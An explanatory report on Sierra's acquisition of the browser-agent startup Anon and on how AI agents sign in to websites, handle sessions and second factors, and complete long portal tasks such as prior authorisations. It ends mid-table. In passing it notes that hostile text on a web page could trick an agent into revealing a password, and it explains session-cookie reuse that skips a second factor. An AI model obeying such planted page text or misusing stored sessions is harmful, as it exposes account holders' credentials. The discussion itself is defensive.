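# Sierra's acquisition of Anon

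## What did Sierra announce, and who are the two companies?

Sierra is a San Francisco company that sells AI agents that answer businesses' customer service calls and messages and, increasingly, carry out customers' requests. On 5 November 2026 it announced that it was acquiring Anon, a much smaller startup whose technology lets AI agents sign in to websites and use them as a person would. Anon's chief executive, Daniel Mason, wrote the announcement, a short post on Sierra's site, and almost everything public about the deal comes from him.

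Mason (2026), in *Sierra acquires Anon*, wrote that Sierra would gain his team's expertise and "access to our technology". He said Sierra's agents already handle billions of customer interactions a year. Anon's expertise is in websites that require a login. Mason argued that most of what people do online happens on these sites, and that a program can often get in only through pages designed for people. Anon had built the tools an agent needs to use them: a way to sign in and manage passwords, the browsers, and the software that guides the agent through a task. Sierra's agents would use these tools when a job requires them to sign in to a site, navigate it or fill in a form. A photograph at the end of the post shows Sierra's two founders with the Anon team of Richárd Hruby, Hardik Patil and Mason.

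### The terms, in one example

On the same day as the Anon post, the US insurer Guardian Life announced that Sierra's agents would handle about a million calls a year from dental practices, as Dina reported in *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* (2026). For example, a receptionist might call before booking a patient in for a crown to ask how much of the cost her insurance will cover.

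A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It could explain how dental cover usually works, but it could not look up this patient. It becomes an *AI agent* when someone runs it in a loop with tools. The model reads the task and picks a step, such as finding the patient's policy. Ordinary software carries out the step and returns the result, which the model uses to pick the next step. The loop continues until the model produces an answer or stops without one.

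The best tool for this would be an *API*, an interface that lets one program use another directly instead of through web pages made for people. The practice's software would send the insurer's software a member number and the code for a crown, and the insurer's software would return the percentage covered, in a fixed format. The insurer could redesign its website without breaking the connection.

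Many organisations have no such interface, or have one that does too little. Anon claims on its site that 70% of software lacks a robust API, but it gives no source there, and it has an interest in a high figure because it sells a way around missing APIs. The insurer may instead have a *portal*, a website where customers or partners log in to do business with it. The receptionist signs in, perhaps types a code sent to her phone, opens the page for checking benefits, enters the member number and reads the answer.

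A *browser agent* is an AI agent that takes the same route, working through a web browser by reading pages, clicking and typing. It can in principle use any site that a person can, which is many more sites than have APIs. It is also easier to disrupt, since a moved button or an unexpected pop-up may cause it to make a mistake.

The agent relies heavily on its *harness* to stay on task. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps its state, checks its work and handles errors. For the dental practice, the harness would supply the browser, track which patient the agent is working on, check that the answer belongs to her and not to another member with the same surname, and start again if the portal logged the agent out halfway. Two browser agents using the same model can therefore differ a good deal in how often they finish the job. Anon had built its own harness.

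The Guardian contract puts Sierra on the insurer's side of the example. Its agent answers the phone for the company that holds the records, and that company can presumably give the agent access to its own systems. An agent working for the dental practice has a harder task, because it needs something from an organisation that may have made no provision for it. Anon's technology is meant for that situation. Mason's two examples of what Sierra's agents now attempt, originating a loan and getting prior authorisation for a medical procedure, both require an agent to use several systems, some of them without APIs.

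### Sierra

Bret Taylor and Clay Bavor founded Sierra in 2023 and launched it in February 2024, according to *Sierra*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. CMSWire noted that Taylor had been co-chief executive of Salesforce, the business-software company, and Bavor had led Google Labs. Taylor is Sierra's chief executive. He also chairs the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*. Salesforce is now a competitor of Sierra. In June 2026 it agreed to buy Fin, which makes AI for customer support, for $3.6 billion.

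Sierra sells to businesses, whose customers talk to its agents. A business builds a single agent that works over the phone, in chat, on WhatsApp and by email, in more than 34 languages by Sierra's count. According to Sacra's profile, voice had overtaken text as the main channel by October 2025, so the typical conversation with a Sierra agent is probably now a phone call.

In 2024, by Sierra's account, most of its customers' agents did little beyond support work, such as tracking orders, helping people fix devices and resetting passwords. By May 2026, the company was listing tasks with more money at stake, including taking the first report of an insurance loss and processing the claim, originating and refinancing mortgages, managing phone subscriptions, and handling billing between healthcare providers and insurers. Agents have since begun to take card payments during calls through the payments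 company Stripe.

Sierra has published a few results for individual customers. Singtel, the Singapore telecoms company, launched its agent in ten weeks and reports resolution rates above 70%. The health insurer Cigna went live in eight weeks and cut patient authentication time by 80%. Sierra selected these success stories itself and did not explain alongside them what counts as a resolution or how long authentication took before. They suggest that large and heavily regulated companies can get an agent into service within a few months, though the customer list is stronger evidence of this than the percentages. In Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), Taylor and Bavor said their customers include JPMorganChase, Wells Fargo, HSBC, Santander, Cigna, Guardian, ADT and hundreds of others. Quartz (2026) adds Blue Cross Blue Shield and Rocket Mortgage.

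Sierra often measures its reach by its share of the Fortune 50, the fifty American companies with the largest revenue. It claimed more than 40% of them as customers in May 2026 and 46% by early November, which would be 23 companies. The percentage doesn't show how much of each company's customer service runs through Sierra. Guardian's million calls a year is one of the few volumes a customer has disclosed, but Guardian shared no targets or financial terms.

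Sierra's revenue has grown very fast. The usual measure for a company like this is annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription or contract revenue expressed as a yearly rate. Sacra estimates that Sierra's ARR was $26 million at the end of 2024 and $130 million a year later. Sierra's *Year two in review* reports more than $150 million at the start of the company's third year. Sacra estimates $200 million for May 2026, and Sierra says it passed $400 million in October.

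An ARR of $400 million means that Sierra was bringing in about $33 million a month at that point, not that it had brought in $400 million over a year. Sierra charges for outcomes, such as a resolved problem or a paid insurance claim, while most software companies charge per user. Its revenue presumably varies with how much its agents get done, so it may be less steady than the word "recurring" suggests.

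In May 2026, Sierra announced that it was raising $950 million at a valuation of over $15 billion. Quartz, citing CNBC, put the valuation at $15.8 billion "post-money", meaning that it includes the new cash. CMSWire noted that Sierra had been valued at $4.5 billion 18 months earlier. On 23 November, eighteen days after the Anon post, Taylor and Bavor announced that they were raising another $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion. The investment firms Greenoaks and Lightspeed Venture Partners are leading the round, and the lead investors from earlier rounds are putting in more money.

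Revenue growth is enough to explain why Sierra's valuation nearly doubled between May and November. If Sacra's estimate for May is right, investors valued Sierra at about 79 times its ARR then and about 75 times in November, so the valuation grew slightly more slowly than ARR. There is no good reason to connect the rise with the purchase of Anon. Taylor and Bavor did not mention Anon when they announced the November round, and Sierra did not need the new money to buy it, since it had said in May that it had more than $1 billion to invest.

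### Anon, and what the announcement leaves out

Anon first built a personal assistant for consumers, then moved on to software that lets other companies' agents sign in to websites and work there. Mason says it raised more than $13 million and sold its product to hundreds of customers, from AI startups to publicly traded companies.

Neither Mason nor Sierra has given a price for the deal. A privately held company can usually keep the terms of a small purchase undisclosed. Anon had raised less than 1% of what Sierra set out to raise in November. That gives a rough sense of their relative size, but it doesn't show what Sierra paid, because startups can sell for many times what they have raised or for less.

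Neither company has given a closing date. Sierra's headline is in the present tense, and Mason wrote that Anon "is joining" Sierra, so the deal could have been completed or only signed at that point. On 20 November, Anon's home page carried a banner with the words "has been acquired by Sierra". The deal has therefore probably closed, though a banner is weak evidence of a legal closing.

The two companies' own sites are the only sources for the acquisition. No news organisation appears to have reported it independently, although the Guardian contract, announced the same day, did get coverage. The law firm Fenwick advertised its work on Sierra's earlier purchase of Takeoff, a company that made agents for long-running tasks. No similar notice has surfaced for Anon, but that means little so soon after the deal.

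The number of people who are moving is also unclear. Read literally, the photograph's caption puts the whole Anon team at three, but it may name only the people who were in the room. Anon advertises a round-the-clock on-call support team and a dedicated implementation team, which would be hard for three people to staff. Mason also thanked "everyone who built Anon with me", which may include people who had already left. *Our Investment in Anon*, a post by early backer USV, mentions "Daniel, Kai and the rest of the team", but no Kai appears in the November caption.

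The phrase "access to our technology" is a little odd for an acquisition, because a buyer that takes over a whole company normally owns its technology. Mason may have meant only that Sierra's agents will be able to use what Anon built. The phrase would also fit a licence, or a deal mainly to hire Anon's people, with Sierra rebuilding the useful parts of the technology inside its own product. Neither company has published anything that shows which of these is right.

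Mason said that some of Anon's largest customers, in banking, healthcare and enterprise software, already use Sierra, and for them the acquisition may mean having one fewer supplier. Startups that have built Anon's software into their own products are in a worse position, because they now depend on a company with a different main business. If they sell customer-service agents, that company is also a direct competitor. Mason thanked the customers who had trusted Anon early but did not tell them whether the product would continue. Two weeks later, Anon's home page still advertised it with a guarantee of more than 99% uptime and listed no date for a shutdown or a move to Sierra.

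## What did Anon build, and how did its product change?

Before starting Anon, Daniel Mason co-founded Spring Labs, which worked on identity and data security for financial companies, and was later a partner at the investment firm Framework Ventures. As AI agents began to appear in early 2023, he saw that an agent acting for someone needs a secure way to sign in as that person, a problem he recognised from his earlier work. He founded Anon that year with Kai Aichholz. Aichholz had been chief technology officer of Alaffia Health, a health technology startup, and before that had worked at Amazon and Goldman Sachs, according to Venture Capital Access Online's copy of Anon's launch press release, *Anon Debuts Integration Platform for the Internet with $6.5M Funding* (2024).

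### From a personal assistant to a login kit

Mason says that Anon's original personal assistant got a lot of early use, though he gives no number, and that the founders came to see a bigger opportunity in supplying other companies that were building agents. He doesn't explain why, but the reasoning was probably that an assistant that books tables and sends messages has to access its user's accounts at the booking site and the messaging service. Other companies building assistants would need the same access, and most would rather buy a way to get it than build their own.

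Mason and his colleagues thought of the new product as "Plaid for AI agents". Plaid gives developers access to banking data through a single API, according to Sacra. A budgeting app using Plaid doesn't need its own connection to each of its users' banks. Anon wanted to connect agents to websites in general in the same way. A developer would build Anon's kit into an app, the user would grant access to an account, and the app could act inside that account.

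Anon's job was harder than connecting apps to banks. Banks all hold much the same kind of data, but the sites Anon supported during its private beta had little in common: LinkedIn, Facebook, Instagram, Uber, Delta Airlines, Amazon, Instacart and the restaurant-booking sites OpenTable and Resy. An app that places orders or sends messages in somebody's name can also do more damage than one that only reads a bank balance.

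The investment firm USV (Union Square Ventures) described Anon's first developer product as an API for sending and receiving messages on a user's behalf across several popular services. At the launch in April 2024, Anon was starting to work with companies whose software would record recruiters' LinkedIn messages to candidates, and with sales teams that wanted to collect orders sent over WhatsApp. It had already worked with the AI companies MultiOn, Delphi and Personal.ai. By its open beta, Anon was also suggesting that developers automate flight check-in, subscription changes, and work on obscure industry-specific sites.

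In all of these cases Anon handled only the login. It collected and checked the user's credentials (the passwords, codes or keys that prove who is signing in) and got through multi-factor authentication, in which a site asks for a second proof such as a code sent to a phone. The developer wrote the script for everything after that. Mason said in the press release that Anon was "critical infrastructure that doesn't involve AI itself". About a year later the company decided that dividing the work this way had been a mistake.

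### The investors' argument and the money

USV based its case for investing in Anon on the original design of the web, in which publishers controlled the websites and users controlled the browsers they read them with. The original specification for HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use to communicate, called the browser the "user agent". USV argued that the web and mobile apps have since drifted towards closed platforms that shut out software of the user's own choosing, partly because of advertising and partly because apps need to be secure and convenient on phones. An AI agent that works for a user is a user agent in the original sense, so it needs the access that browsers once had. USV thought Anon could provide that access as an "identity layer" for agents, even on sites with no open API.

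The history is fair, but it supports Anon less directly than USV implied. A browser runs on the user's computer, while Anon's integrations ran on Anon's infrastructure, so a user who escaped one company's control over an account would have depended on Anon to reach it. USV accepted that platforms had closed partly for security, and that reason still applies to AI agents. USV also argued for giving control back to individuals, but Anon went on to do most of its business with large companies.

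Anon had raised $6.5 million by its launch in April 2024. USV and Abstract Ventures led the seed round, and Impatient Ventures and ex/ante had led a smaller, earlier one. Blocktower Ventures also invested. The individual investors included Ryan Hoover, founder of the product-listing site Product Hunt; Scott Belsky, then chief product officer of Adobe; Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit; and Gokul Rajaram, an early Google employee.

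Mason's total of more than $13 million by the time of the deal leaves at least $6.5 million unaccounted for. It most likely came from a later round that Anon did not publicise. API Evangelist's *Anon*, a directory profile from July 2026, gives a total of $14 million from Forerunner Ventures, USV and Abstract Ventures, which may well be the same sum as Mason's, rounded differently. Forerunner was not among the investors named in 2024, but it lists Anon on its site among its investments in AI infrastructure, without an amount or a date. It also says that its first investment in a company is usually between $1 million and $15 million, so it could have supplied most of the missing money by itself.

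### From signing in to finishing the job

In 2025 Anon gave up the customers it had launched with. It had nearly 70 paying customers, mostly startups, and the business they brought was growing every month. Anon's *From Authentication to Automation*, a post written before the third quarter of that year, explained the decision.

One reason was that the startups' agents did things of little value. They collected social media profiles and booked flights, which saved somebody a few minutes at a time. Anon's larger clients were automating what it called "jobs", meaning procedures that a company repeatedly pays people to carry out. The difference matters because making browser automation reliable takes a lot of work. Somebody has to learn how a site behaves, what goes wrong on it and how to recover, and that takes roughly the same effort whether the agent will use the site ten times or ten thousand.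 Anon thought many consumer agent companies, including its own early customer MultiOn, had put a lot of engineering into problems that could never justify it.

Anon's other reason was that it couldn't control the results. For example, if a startup's agent used Anon to sign in to an airline's site and then booked the wrong date, the startup would have less reason to keep paying for logins, even though the login had worked. "Their failure was our failure," Anon wrote. It therefore decided to handle the whole procedure, from signing in and finding the right pages to extracting the data, converting it into a useful format and delivering it.

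Mason seems to have held a similar view of the wider market. The notes to his interview on the InProd podcast, *The Infrastructure of Trust for Agents with Daniel Mason (Anon)*, list as a topic why the most successful uses of AI may be few but very deep. The interview also had chapters on learning from the market and on deterministic workflows, in which software follows a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting a model choose each one.

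Anon called dropping its startup customers one of the hardest decisions a startup can make, but the decision looks easier given the growth it reported. Anon said its contract values rose more than 80-fold as it moved from selling components to handling complete workflows. If that compares a typical new contract with a typical old one, a single new customer brought in more than all of the nearly 70 startups combined. But Anon didn't publish the starting figure or the number of new contracts. For example, an 80-fold rise from $1,000 a year would be $80,000, a modest contract for a large bank.

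Companies could build agents with the new product themselves or, if they were among Anon's largest customers, have Anon build and deploy the agents for them. Anon promised the visual tool for building agents for the third quarter of 2025 and was advertising it on its home page by the time of the deal. A user records a procedure by carrying it out, edits the steps by dragging them, tests the agent in a hosted browser and sets it running. The agent returns the data as a spreadsheet, a PDF or structured text that other software can read. The largest customers were in banking, healthcare and enterprise software. Mason dates Anon's work for them to the year before the acquisition, although the 2025 post indicates that some of it had begun earlier.

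Mason didn't name any of these large customers. Homebase is the only business customer quoted on Anon's home page. Its product lead credited Anon with helping it create "fast and friendly solutions for our small business customers". On the same page, Anon advertises a SOC 2 Type II report, completed in July 2025, in which independent auditors examined its security controls. Large companies commonly ask suppliers for one before sharing sensitive data, so the timing fits the move towards banks and healthcare.

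The home page is mostly about getting data out of websites. Mason's announcement focuses more on taking actions in them, such as filling in forms. Sierra's agents will need to do both. An agent that looks up how much of a dental crown a patient's insurance covers only has to read the answer correctly, but one that originates a loan also has to enter information, and its mistakes may be harder to undo.

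### A product for the other side

Until February 2026, Anon helped agents get through logins designed for people. That month it began promoting AgentGate, a product for website owners. Mason's account of the company leaves out this change. With AgentGate, a software company would add a few lines of code to its site so that agents could find the service, request access and receive their own credentials, with a person overseeing the process.

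Anon's *The agent economy* (2026) made the sales pitch that agents would soon be the fastest-growing group of software users, so every "contact sales" button and every CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out) would cost a company revenue. It gave very precise statistics, such as an average of 47 seconds between an agent's signing up and its first use of an API, but no sources for them. It also warned that products used mainly through web pages were "invisible to agents", even though Anon's main product was meant to let agents use such pages.

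To show how few sites were ready, Anon scored 844 of them on a scale of 0 to 100. According to Anon's *How we built the AgentGate benchmark* (2026), its software gathered information about each site, and the language model Claude Sonnet awarded points in seven categories, including the quality of the API documentation and the difficulty of signing up. A site then lost 25 points if an agent could not open an account and obtain API credentials without human help, and 98.7% of the sites lost those points. The average score was 53, and Anon estimated that it would have been about 78 without the deduction.

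Anon said openly that AgentGate existed to fill this gap, so the biggest penalty in its benchmark was for lacking the product Anon sold. The finding behind the penalty is still believable, because hardly any company had a reason to let software open accounts unsupervised. But it has little bearing on an insurer's portal, where the dental practice already has an account and the agent's problem is using it.

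AgentGate may never have become much of a business. In spring 2026, Anon's *Documentation* for the platform and its setup guide for website owners, *Get Started*, were still marked "Coming Soon". In March, Anon was describing itself as a company that "benchmarks how AI-agent-ready websites are" and inviting people to join a waitlist. By July, API Evangelist was describing an enterprise platform for browser agents, sold through direct contact with the company, and reported no public kit that developers could sign up for. The home page that later carried the Sierra banner also advertised browser agents. AgentGate looks like an experiment that ran alongside the main business for a few months. It may also have been a hedge, since Anon's browser agents would be less useful if websites began to give agents a dedicated way to access them.

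### What the usage figures measure

Mason credits Anon with hundreds of customers and hundreds of thousands of complex tasks completed in production, meaning in real use.

Mason's figure of hundreds of customers is hard to reconcile with Anon's earlier one. Anon had nearly 70 paying startups in 2025, then dropped them to concentrate on fewer, larger contracts. It could have gained hundreds of customers since then, but that would be surprising for a company that sold to each one directly. Mason more likely counted everyone who had ever used the product, perhaps including developers who tried the beta without paying. His wording, "a product used by hundreds of customers", allows for that. Anon could have had far fewer customers when Sierra bought it.

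The task figure is more impressive because it suggests sustained use of the technology. If it means 300,000 tasks over the two and a half years between the launch and the deal, the average would be about 10,000 a month. That is far fewer than the billions of conversations Sierra claims, but a browser task can take much longer than a phone call, and 300,000 of them would have exposed Anon to many of the ways websites fail.

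A buyer would most want to know how many tasks the agents attempted. With 300,000 completed tasks, a 99% success rate would mean about 3,000 failures, and a 90% rate about 33,000. Mason calls reliability "the hardest problem in browser use" and says it became Anon's central focus, so the company presumably tracked its success rate closely. He didn't publish that rate, and Anon's uptime guarantee is no substitute, because an agent can enter the wrong member number while every server is running normally.

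Mason doesn't define a "complex" task either. He says that Anon's agents could run for hours on a single task and recover when something broke, but not how often they did so. A total in the hundreds of thousands could be mostly short jobs, such as signing in and downloading a statement, with a few long ones. He also doesn't say how often a person had to step in, which would affect the cost of the service and how much of the work the agents did.

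## How does an AI agent sign in to a website and finish a task there?

US health insurers often pay for an expensive scan or operation only if they have approved it first. Getting this approval, known as *prior authorisation*, can take a clinic hours and keep the patient waiting for days. Suppose a clinic needs approval for a knee scan, and the insurer takes requests through its portal but has no API for them. Someone at the clinic has to sign in, find the patient, fill in several pages about her diagnosis and earlier treatment, attach the doctor's notes and submit the request.

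Neither Sierra nor Anon has published how its agents would file a prior authorisation request. The closest public account comes from Silna Health, which handles these requests for healthcare providers and built its own browser agents. Prasad and Campbell wrote in *Autonomous Browser Agents in the Enterprise* that the agents submit nearly 20% of Silna's prior authorisations. Silna's methods show how such a system can work, though Anon's may have been different.

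### Giving the agent permission

The clinic's office manager has an account on the portal, and she first has to let the agent use it. The best way would be *OAuth*, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Many people have used it to connect an app to their Google account. They sign in on Google's own page, which shows the access the app is requesting, such as permission to read their calendar. If they agree, Google gives the app a token, a long string of characters that works only for the calendar. They can cancel the token later without changing their password.

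OAuth works only if the website supports it, because the website issues the token and enforces its limits. An insurer with no API for prior authorisation is unlikely to offer a token for it. Anon's alternative didn't require the website's support. The office manager would click "Connect Account" in the clinic's software, install a Chrome extension and sign in on the insurer's own login page, according to Anon's *Securely collect and connect end-user accounts to your application*, part of the developer documentation for its 2024–25 product. Anon would then encrypt and store the signed-in session, and the clinic's software could use it from then on. She could end access by logging out of her account, according to Anon's *Security*.

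Anon compared this process to OAuth. The two would look much the same to the office manager, but they are very different for the insurer. With OAuth, the insurer would know that a program was asking for access, and could let it file requests but not change the clinic's bank details. With Anon's method, the insurer is not part of the agreement, and the agent can do anything on the portal that the office manager can.

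### Passwords, sessions and codes

A browser requests each page separately, so the portal needs a way to recognise the office manager after she signs in. It gives her browser a *cookie*, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every request. Her *session* lasts as long as the portal accepts the cookie. If somebody loads that cookie into a different browser, the portal usually treats that browser as signed in, without asking for a password or a second code. Anon's *TypeScript SDK Reference (v0.7.1)* describes scripts that run in a browser loaded with a cookie in this way.

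Anon kept sessions, so it could say that it stored no usernames or passwords. The home page that carried the Sierra banner, Anon's *Agents that turn login screens into data streams*, still includes the line that credentials are "never stored". Storing sessions instead of passwords gives some protection, because a thief who steals a session can't try the same password at the clinic's bank, and the session eventually expires. Until then, the thief can use the account without passing the second factor.

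Saved sessions work best on sites that keep people signed in for a long time. Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents, advertises that a customer can complete multi-factor authentication once and reuse the session while it stays valid. But Silna found that some insurers' portals time out after ten minutes. When a session ends, someone has to sign in again, and Anon's software could prompt the user to do so. Those prompts would be a nuisance for an office manager whose agent works through the night, so a clinic with many requests needs a system that can sign in by itself.

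An agent that signs in with a password has to enter it on the website, preferably without showing it to the model. Whatever the model reads goes to the company that runs it and may end up in logs, and hostile text on a web page might trick the agent into repeating the password. The usual solution is to let the model find the password box and have ordinary software fill it in.

Anon's *Login Machine*, an open-source program built by Richárd Hruby and a colleague, signs in to a website one screen at a time. It takes a screenshot of the login page and a cut-down copy of the page's code, which an AI model uses to identify the screen as one of six kinds, such as a login form, a choice of accounts or a loading page. For a login form, the model lists the boxes and where to find them. The program then asks the user for the values and types them straight into the page. It repeats the process with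 a new screenshot, so it works whether the password box is on the same page as the email box or on a later one.

Anon had previously written a separate login script for every site. In *I replaced 100 login scripts with a browser agent loop* (2026), an Anon engineer explained that a script could fail if a site renamed its email box or a cookie notice covered the button. Different kinds of account also took different routes through the same login, so Anon might have to maintain many hundreds of routes for a hundred sites.

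The password manager 1Password offers a stricter version for Anthropic's Claude. The agent asks for a login, and the account holder approves the request in the 1Password app. The agent stops reading the page while 1Password fills in and submits the form. If the submission fails, 1Password clears the login fields before the agent resumes reading. 1Password fills in a password only on the website saved with it, and the approval expires when the agent's session ends or after nine hours, whichever comes first.

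Silna's agents, by contrast, request and receive the username and password, which suggests that the model sees them. Silna relies on agreements that its model providers will keep no data. That is weaker protection than hiding the password from the model, because it depends on other companies keeping to a contract.

After the password, the portal may require a second factor, which has to come from an authorised person or from a device or inbox that the account holder has made available. With the Login Machine, the office manager would type in the code from her phone when prompted. Silna's agents get the code without her. Authenticator apps calculate codes from a stored secret and the current time, so Silna keeps the secret and calculates the codes itself. Codes sent by text message go to a phone number that Silna controls.

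Emailed codes were harder because they all went to one shared inbox, and several agents might be signing in at once. Silna made the agents take turns, so each one triggers the email, waits for it and finishes signing in before the next one starts. A five-minute limit prevents one failed login from holding up the others.

A second factor protects an account because someone who steals the password still lacks the phone. If one system holds both the password and the secret that generates the login codes, anyone who breaks into it gets both. A person can approve every login instead, but then the agent has to wait until that person is available.

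### Filling in the request

After signing in, the agent works through the form one action at a time, and the harness gives the model a new description of the page after each action.

The page's code is the fullest description, but it is often too long to be useful. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) gives the example of a text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that took more than 100 lines of code but only two entries in the *accessibility tree*. Browsers produce this tree for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people, so it leaves out decoration and lists the headings, boxes and buttons with their labels. It works badly on sites whose designers didn't label things properly. The agent may also try to click a button covered by a pop-up if the tree doesn't show that the pop-up is in the way.

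A screenshot shows the pop-up, but the model has to work out exactly where to click. Vardanyan found that models often missed small targets, such as the days in a calendar. In October 2025 he saw OpenAI's Atlas browser take several minutes to pick a date. His own agent therefore combined the tree with occasional screenshots. Models have since become better at using screenshots, and they get only screenshots in the main tests of *OS-Omni* (2026), a newer benchmark.

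Suppose the insurer's form has a box for the date when the knee pain began. The harness lists it as element 39, a text box with that label. The model outputs an instruction to type "12 March" into element 39, and the harness carries it out. The next description of the page includes an error message requiring the date in figures, so the model tries "03/12/2026". The agents in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) worked much like this. At every step the model received its instructions, its last action, any error message, the page's address and a list of clickable elements, each with a short identifier.

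A prior authorisation can take fifty or more of these steps. Prasad and Campbell found that agents with the full history began to reconsider decisions they had made twenty steps earlier, so Silna keeps the recent screenshots and actions and summarises or drops the rest.

The portals also have rules that newcomers wouldn't guess. On some, clicking "Submit" before "Save" erases everything the user has typed, without warning. Staff who know the portals write plain-English instructions for each one, including rules like this, and the agent reads them before it starts. When an insurer changes its site, the staff edit the instructions, and no programmer has to change the code. The portals have no test versions and Silna can't file fake requests, so it tries out changes on a share of its real submissions and watches the results.

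Silna stops an agent as soon as the agent reports that it has submitted the request, because it might click "Cancel" by accident if given another turn. Silna also stops any agent that hasn't finished after fifty steps and passes the case to a person. If the portal produces a confirmation, software checks it for the right patient, the right procedure and a reference number. This check matters more than the agent's own report, because an agent that has misread a page will also be wrong about whether it succeeded.

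### When the job takes hours

A long job is more likely to be interrupted. The computer running the agent may crash, the portal may end the session, or the insurer may take days to reply. The harness has to save the agent's progress outside the model, because the model can't be relied on to retain it.

At first, Silna saved its agents' progress only at certain points, so a crash lost any work done since the last save. That was tolerable with a few dozen agents a day but not with thousands, partly because Silna updated its own software several times a day and each update could interrupt running agents. Silna then rebuilt the system so that every call to the model and every action is a separate step, with its result saved in a database. If one computer fails, another can continue from the last completed step.

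This is a form of *durable execution*. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) defines this as a system that records the result of each step involving the outside world. After a failure, the program runs again from the start but uses the recorded results instead of repeating completed steps. For the knee scan, it wouldn't have to extract the diagnosis from the doctor's notes again.

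The record can't restore a crashed browser, however. The cookie may be gone, along with any part of the form that the portal had not saved. The agent has to sign in again and check what the portal has saved before it continues.

The riskiest moment is just after the agent clicks "Submit". Suppose the insurer receives the request, but the connection fails before the confirmation page loads. The record shows that the agent started the step but not that it finished. A system that retries unfinished steps will then file a second request for the same scan. tianpan.co's *Durable Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with refunds, where a retry would pay the customer twice. Systems that assign jobs to computers commonly guarantee that each job will run "at least once", which suits the clinic for reading a document but not for submitting a form.

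APIs can prevent duplicate requests with an idempotency key, a unique reference that the clinic's software attaches to its request. If the insurer's software has already received that key, it returns the first result instead of creating a second request. A form made for people rarely has a place for such a key, so a browser agent has to check whether the request went through. It should look in the portal's list of recent requests for this patient and this scan. If the request is there, the agent copies the reference number. If it isn't, the portal may be slow, so the agent should wait and look again before resubmitting, and ask a person if it still can't tell.

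The harness has to make the agent do this. *Agent Loops Need Checkpoints, Not Just Context* (2026) recommends saving the agent's state before every action that changes something outside the agent, rechecking the situation after any pause, and limiting retries.

Durable execution doesn't make the agent's work correct either, as Prakash warns. If the agent opened the record of another patient with the same surname at step four and the system crashed at step thirty, the agent would resume with the wrong patient's record. Saved results can also go out of date, for example if the patient changes insurer while the clinic waits for a decision or the portal gets a new form. Prakash lists changes to the agent's code during a task among the remaining problems.

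Some portals end a session when the same account signs in somewhere else, so agents sharing a login can log each other out. For those portals, Silna keeps several logins and assigns one to each agent for the length of its session. If all of them are in use, the next agent waits.

### What Anon had for each step

Mason listed four components of Anon's technology: authentication and credential handling, browser infrastructure, an agent harness, and a kit that developers could build into their products. The first covers everything from the office manager's permission to the second factor, and is the best documented because it was Anon's original product.

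The browser infrastructure supplies the browser the agent works in. According to Anon's *Typescript SDK Reference*, Anon ran the browser unless the developer chose to provide one. The user could watch the agent's browser live, and the developer could keep logs and screenshots. By default, a page had 30 seconds to load, and the browser shut down after 15 minutes. Fifteen minutes would be enough to send a message, but perhaps not to complete a long prior authorisation. Developers could raise the limit, which is consistent with Mason's statement that Anon's agents ran for hours on a single task, but the default suggests that Anon first designed the system for much shorter jobs.

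For its healthcare work, Silna runs each browser session in a separate container, a sealed-off environment that it destroys afterwards, and keeps a video of everything the agent did. Anon also advertised isolated environments and audit logs, but described them in less detail.

Anon published little about its harness, even though Mason called reliability the company's central focus. The Login Machine suggests its approach, although it only handles signing in. It checks that each box or button the model names exists on the live page. If one doesn't, the model gets the error message and up to three attempts to correct itself. Nothing Anon has published shows how its agents recovered from a failure halfway through a form, whether it used durable execution, or how it avoided submitting a request twice.

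With the developer kit, a programmer could use the other parts from inside another product. Anon's *Run Authenticated Sessions* shows an example in which a few lines of code fetch a user's saved session and open her Instagram messages. The kit dates from when Anon handled only the login, and the version Sierra acquired may be quite different.

### API, script or browser agent?

Before language models, a clinic without an API could automate a portal with a fixed script, a program that clicks and types in an order set by a programmer. Scripts are still much faster and cheaper than browser agents when the portal stays the same. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) built a script and a browser agent to download breast scan reports from a laboratory's portal for a doctor in Brazil. They tested both on reports for the same 69 patients and repeated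 the test a week later.

The script took 16 seconds per patient and the agent 207. Each report cost 3 cents with the script and 19 cents with the agent. The script found all 142 reports over the two rounds. The agent missed five in the first round and none in the second, with the same patients and the same portal. (The paper also gives both programs a perfect score for downloading every patient's reports, which is hard to reconcile with the five that the agent missed.)

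These results probably make agents look worse than they now are, because Schulz and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and old model. The portal's layout also didn't change during the test, so the test didn't measure the agent's main advantage, which is adapting to such changes. Even so, the agent cost only 19 cents, while an employee paid $20 an hour would cost about $1.15 for the same three and a half minutes.

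Granted, an app that helps patients deal with their insurers, used scripts to sign in to insurers' portals. Cybriwsky reported in *AI-Powered Browser Automation for Insurance Portal Auth* that the scripts took about 30 seconds but worked for only four big insurers, and broke when those insurers changed their login pages. An agent took 90 seconds or more, but it could handle those changes and portals that were new to Granted. Most of the delay came from messages going back and forth to the browser, so a faster model alone would not have made the agent as fast as the scripts.

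Granted ended up using both scripts and a model. Its system tries the script first and switches to the model if the page differs from what the script was written for. A simple prompt about the current page is often enough. The full agent handles unusual pages, such as a login page with a separate box for each digit of the code. This brought the time for big insurers' portals back to about 30 seconds, but unfamiliar portals still took 90 seconds or more.

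An agent can also write the script. In *AutoRPA* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent carries out a task a few times and other models turn its actions into a program. An instruction such as "click element 2" becomes a search for the box labelled "password", which still works if the box moves. When the program fails, the agent continues from that point, and its solution goes into the next version. In tests, the finished programs used 82% to 96% fewer tokens, the fragments of text that model providers charge for. Anon's tool for recording and replaying a procedure suggests that the company also mixed fixed steps with decisions by a model, though it hasn't said in what proportion.

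Neither Schulz and colleagues nor Cybriwsky timed an API call. It should be faster than either alternative, because it doesn't load pages and usually takes seconds at most.

| | API | Fixed script | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually seconds or less | 16 seconds per patient (Schulz and colleagues); about 30 seconds to sign in (Cybriwsky) | 207 seconds per patient; 90 seconds or more to sign in |
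| Cost of use | Very low, once the insurer has built it | 3 cents per report, plus a programmer's time for each portal | 19 cents per report, plus instructions and checking |
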